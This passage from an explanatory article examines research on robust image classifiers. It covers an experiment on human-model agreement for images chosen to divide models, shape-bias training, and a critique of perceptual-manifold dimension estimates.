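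Sixty people each classified 168 of the images with no time limit, and ten people judged each image. For each image, they chose between the two classes used to make it and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. A model's choice was whichever of the two classes it assigned the higher probability.

| Predictor of a participant's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | made to set it against another model | 51.3% |
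| ConvNeXt-L | made to set it against another model | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | made to set it against another model | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | made to set it against another model | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | the same sets of images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| The same four models | made with pairs of the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust models | all 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| Another participant | all 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

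Ambiguous images do not explain the low agreement, because the four models agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even on images that all ten people classified the same way. When people said they were certain, the models matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their choices, while the majority of the other participants matched at least 92.6%.

### How selecting for disagreement affects the figures

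The search makes some of this result inevitable. Two models classify each image differently, and people can choose only between those two classes, so every answer matches exactly one of the models. The two models' agreement rates on their shared images must therefore add up to 100%, and the average across all four models must be about 50%, as it is in the table (50.0%).

A 50% average would appear even if the models agreed with people about almost everything else. In the one-dimensional example, each classifier correctly labels 90% of the numbers between −2 and 2, but only half of those between −0.4 and 0.4, where the two classifiers disagree.

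But the search does not force all four models to score close to 50%. If one classifier in the example had switched at 0, as the oracle does, it would have been right about every controversial number and its rival wrong about all of them. Reznik and colleagues simulated the same situation for their experiment by generating answers from one model's preferences, with realistic variation between people. That model agreed with the simulated people on 85.5% to 87.9% of its controversial images. With one model at 87%, the other three would have to average about 38% for the overall average to be 50%.

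The experiment therefore shows that none of the four models comes close to matching the average person, and that none is clearly better than the others. It did not measure how often robust models disagree with people on images not selected for disagreement.

The 17 further models give better evidence of a general gap because the researchers did not use them to make or choose the images, so the design did not fix their average of 67.3%. Individual models ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, all well below the 81.3% agreement between two people.

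The choice of images still affects this comparison, because they were chosen to divide robust models but not to divide people. An image that divides two robust models is probably one that other robust models classify unreliably too, and the 17 models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. The 14-point gap holds for this collection but could be much smaller for ordinary photographs.

A fairer test would also include images designed to make people disagree. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may have their own weaknesses, which are hard to find because experimenters cannot easily target one person's vision. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) takes a step toward such a test by generating images on networks' class boundaries to study how people's perception varies.

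Having people choose between only two labels is another limitation. Since the generator mixed two classes, an image could contain something of both, or nothing that people would name unprompted. People's high agreement shows that they usually found one label more fitting than the other, but it doesn't show that the label is correct.

### Robust accuracy and agreement with people

More robust models did not agree noticeably more with people. Across the 17 models, agreement with people had correlations of −0.31 to 0.15 with model size, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under a PGD attack, and none was statistically significant. With only 17 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so there could still be a modest relationship. All 17 models were also fairly robust, with AutoAttack scores between 38.8% and 61.4%.

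Reznik and colleagues do not regard the disagreement as a failure of robustness in the usual sense. Adversarial training directly constrains a model's answers only near the training photographs. Perturbations designed for robust models can change what people see, so the models and people respond to some of the same features, but they can weigh those features differently and draw the boundary in different places.

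Other kinds of training can bring models closer to people on some tests. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that began blurred, with weak contrast and colour, and sharpened on a schedule based on human development from birth to age 25. They tested the networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with elephant skin. Adults favour the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network favoured it 34% of the time, and networks trained on the schedule favoured it 70% to 90% of the time.

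The version that reached 70% was also slightly more accurate than the standard network on ordinary pictures (65.0% versus 63.0%). Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to adversarial attacks, although their method does not train on attacked images. Favouring shape is only one aspect of human judgment, so a network that favours shape could still put the boundary between a lion and a golden retriever in the wrong place.

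### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues compare networks with people in a different way, by estimating how many dimensions each class occupies. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class c as the set of all images that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

PM = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). The set includes photographs of cats, as well as any static that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence.

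To sample from the set, the researchers start with random static, with each value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in the class, keep all values between 0 and 1, and stop when confidence passes 90%. Each new starting static gives another sample.

One estimate of dimension, the *participation ratio*, depends on how widely the samples spread in each direction. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the principal directions of the samples, then

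PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 10. The ratio stays low when most of the variation is in a few directions, even if the samples vary a little in all the others.

The other estimate uses each sample's distances to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and second nearest, r₂. In a set of d dimensions, r₂/r₁ exceeds m for a fraction m^(−d) of the samples. With m = 1.1, that fraction is 39% in ten dimensions and 0.007% in a hundred, so d can be estimated from the ratios. An accurate estimate needs exponentially more samples as d grows, so the large values below are lower bounds.

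| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network's manifold | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks' manifolds | about 250 | about 150 or more |
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | 20 to 24 |

Across 18 networks, both estimates of the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The participation ratio showed the same trend among robust ImageNet models. Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the manifolds' high dimension, and conclude that solving the problem requires networks whose manifolds have as few dimensions as people's.

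### Why photographs are the wrong comparison

The figure of 10 describes only photographs, but people would also confidently recognise slightly noisy copies of them. If people tolerate every small perturbation, the human counterpart of a network's manifold extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions.

Networks' manifolds also extend in every direction. A network's confidence changes continuously, so if it is above 90% for one image, it stays above 90% for all sufficiently similar images. Strictly speaking, the human set and the manifolds of ordinary and robust networks therefore all have 3,072 dimensions. This objection comes from the definitions, not from an experiment.

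It does not follow that the participation ratio of the human set is close to 3,072, because a very thin set can extend in every direction and still have a low ratio. Suppose the photographs of a class have a participation ratio of 10, and each value has a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding independent noise to every value, and ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, changes the ratio as follows:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Participation ratio |
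|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 232 |

The human figure depends on how much noise people tolerate and how often noisy images appear in the sample. A fair comparison would use the network's sampling method, starting from static and changing it until people confidently saw a cat. Those images would probably keep much of the static. However, human judgment provides no gradient to guide this search.

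The sampling method also affects the networks' figures. Random static has a participation ratio of 3,072, because all its values vary equally and independently. If a slight change to the static makes a network confident, the samples are still almost entirely static and their ratio stays near 3,072. The figure of 3,060 may therefore largely reflect how close random static is to each of the network's classes.

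In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found separate evidence that these sets are very large. They searched for images of a class within random flat slices of the image space, which has D dimensions. If a slice needs k dimensions before it usually contains such an image, the class has an effective dimension of about D − k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, where D is 3,072, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000, although the searches started from photographs.

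But Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional classes tended to be more accurate and to cope better with random noise and other common distortions, so a low dimension is not a general sign of good vision. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues measured dimension differently and did not test adversarial attacks.

The objection about photographs doesn't affect the correlation with robust accuracy across the 18 networks, because the correlation compares networks only with one another. But the correlation may have a simpler cause. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A fixed threshold of 90% therefore excludes many pictures of cats from a robust network's cat manifold, which could by itself make the manifold look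 smaller.

The samples themselves are stronger evidence that the networks disagree with people, because they don't depend on an estimate of dimension. A network with 43% robust accuracy still gave confident labels to images that look like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, but those for most other classes were not. The researchers judged the images themselves, without a panel to confirm their impressions, though few people would recognise an object in the images that look like noise.

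The claim that robustness requires a dimension as low as that of photographs does not hold up. A classifier that agreed with people about every image would also label noisy images of cats as cats, and nobody knows what its participation ratio would be.

Even the researchers' simplified model gives little reason to aim for 10 dimensions. It treats a manifold as a flat d-dimensional ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid is wide and d is small, the average squared distance to it from a random image is about (D − d)/6. That is 470 for d = 250 and 510 for d = 10, so the reduction would increase the distance itself by only about 4%. In this model, the remaining gap between robust networks and photographs is too small to explain why attacks on those networks still succeed.
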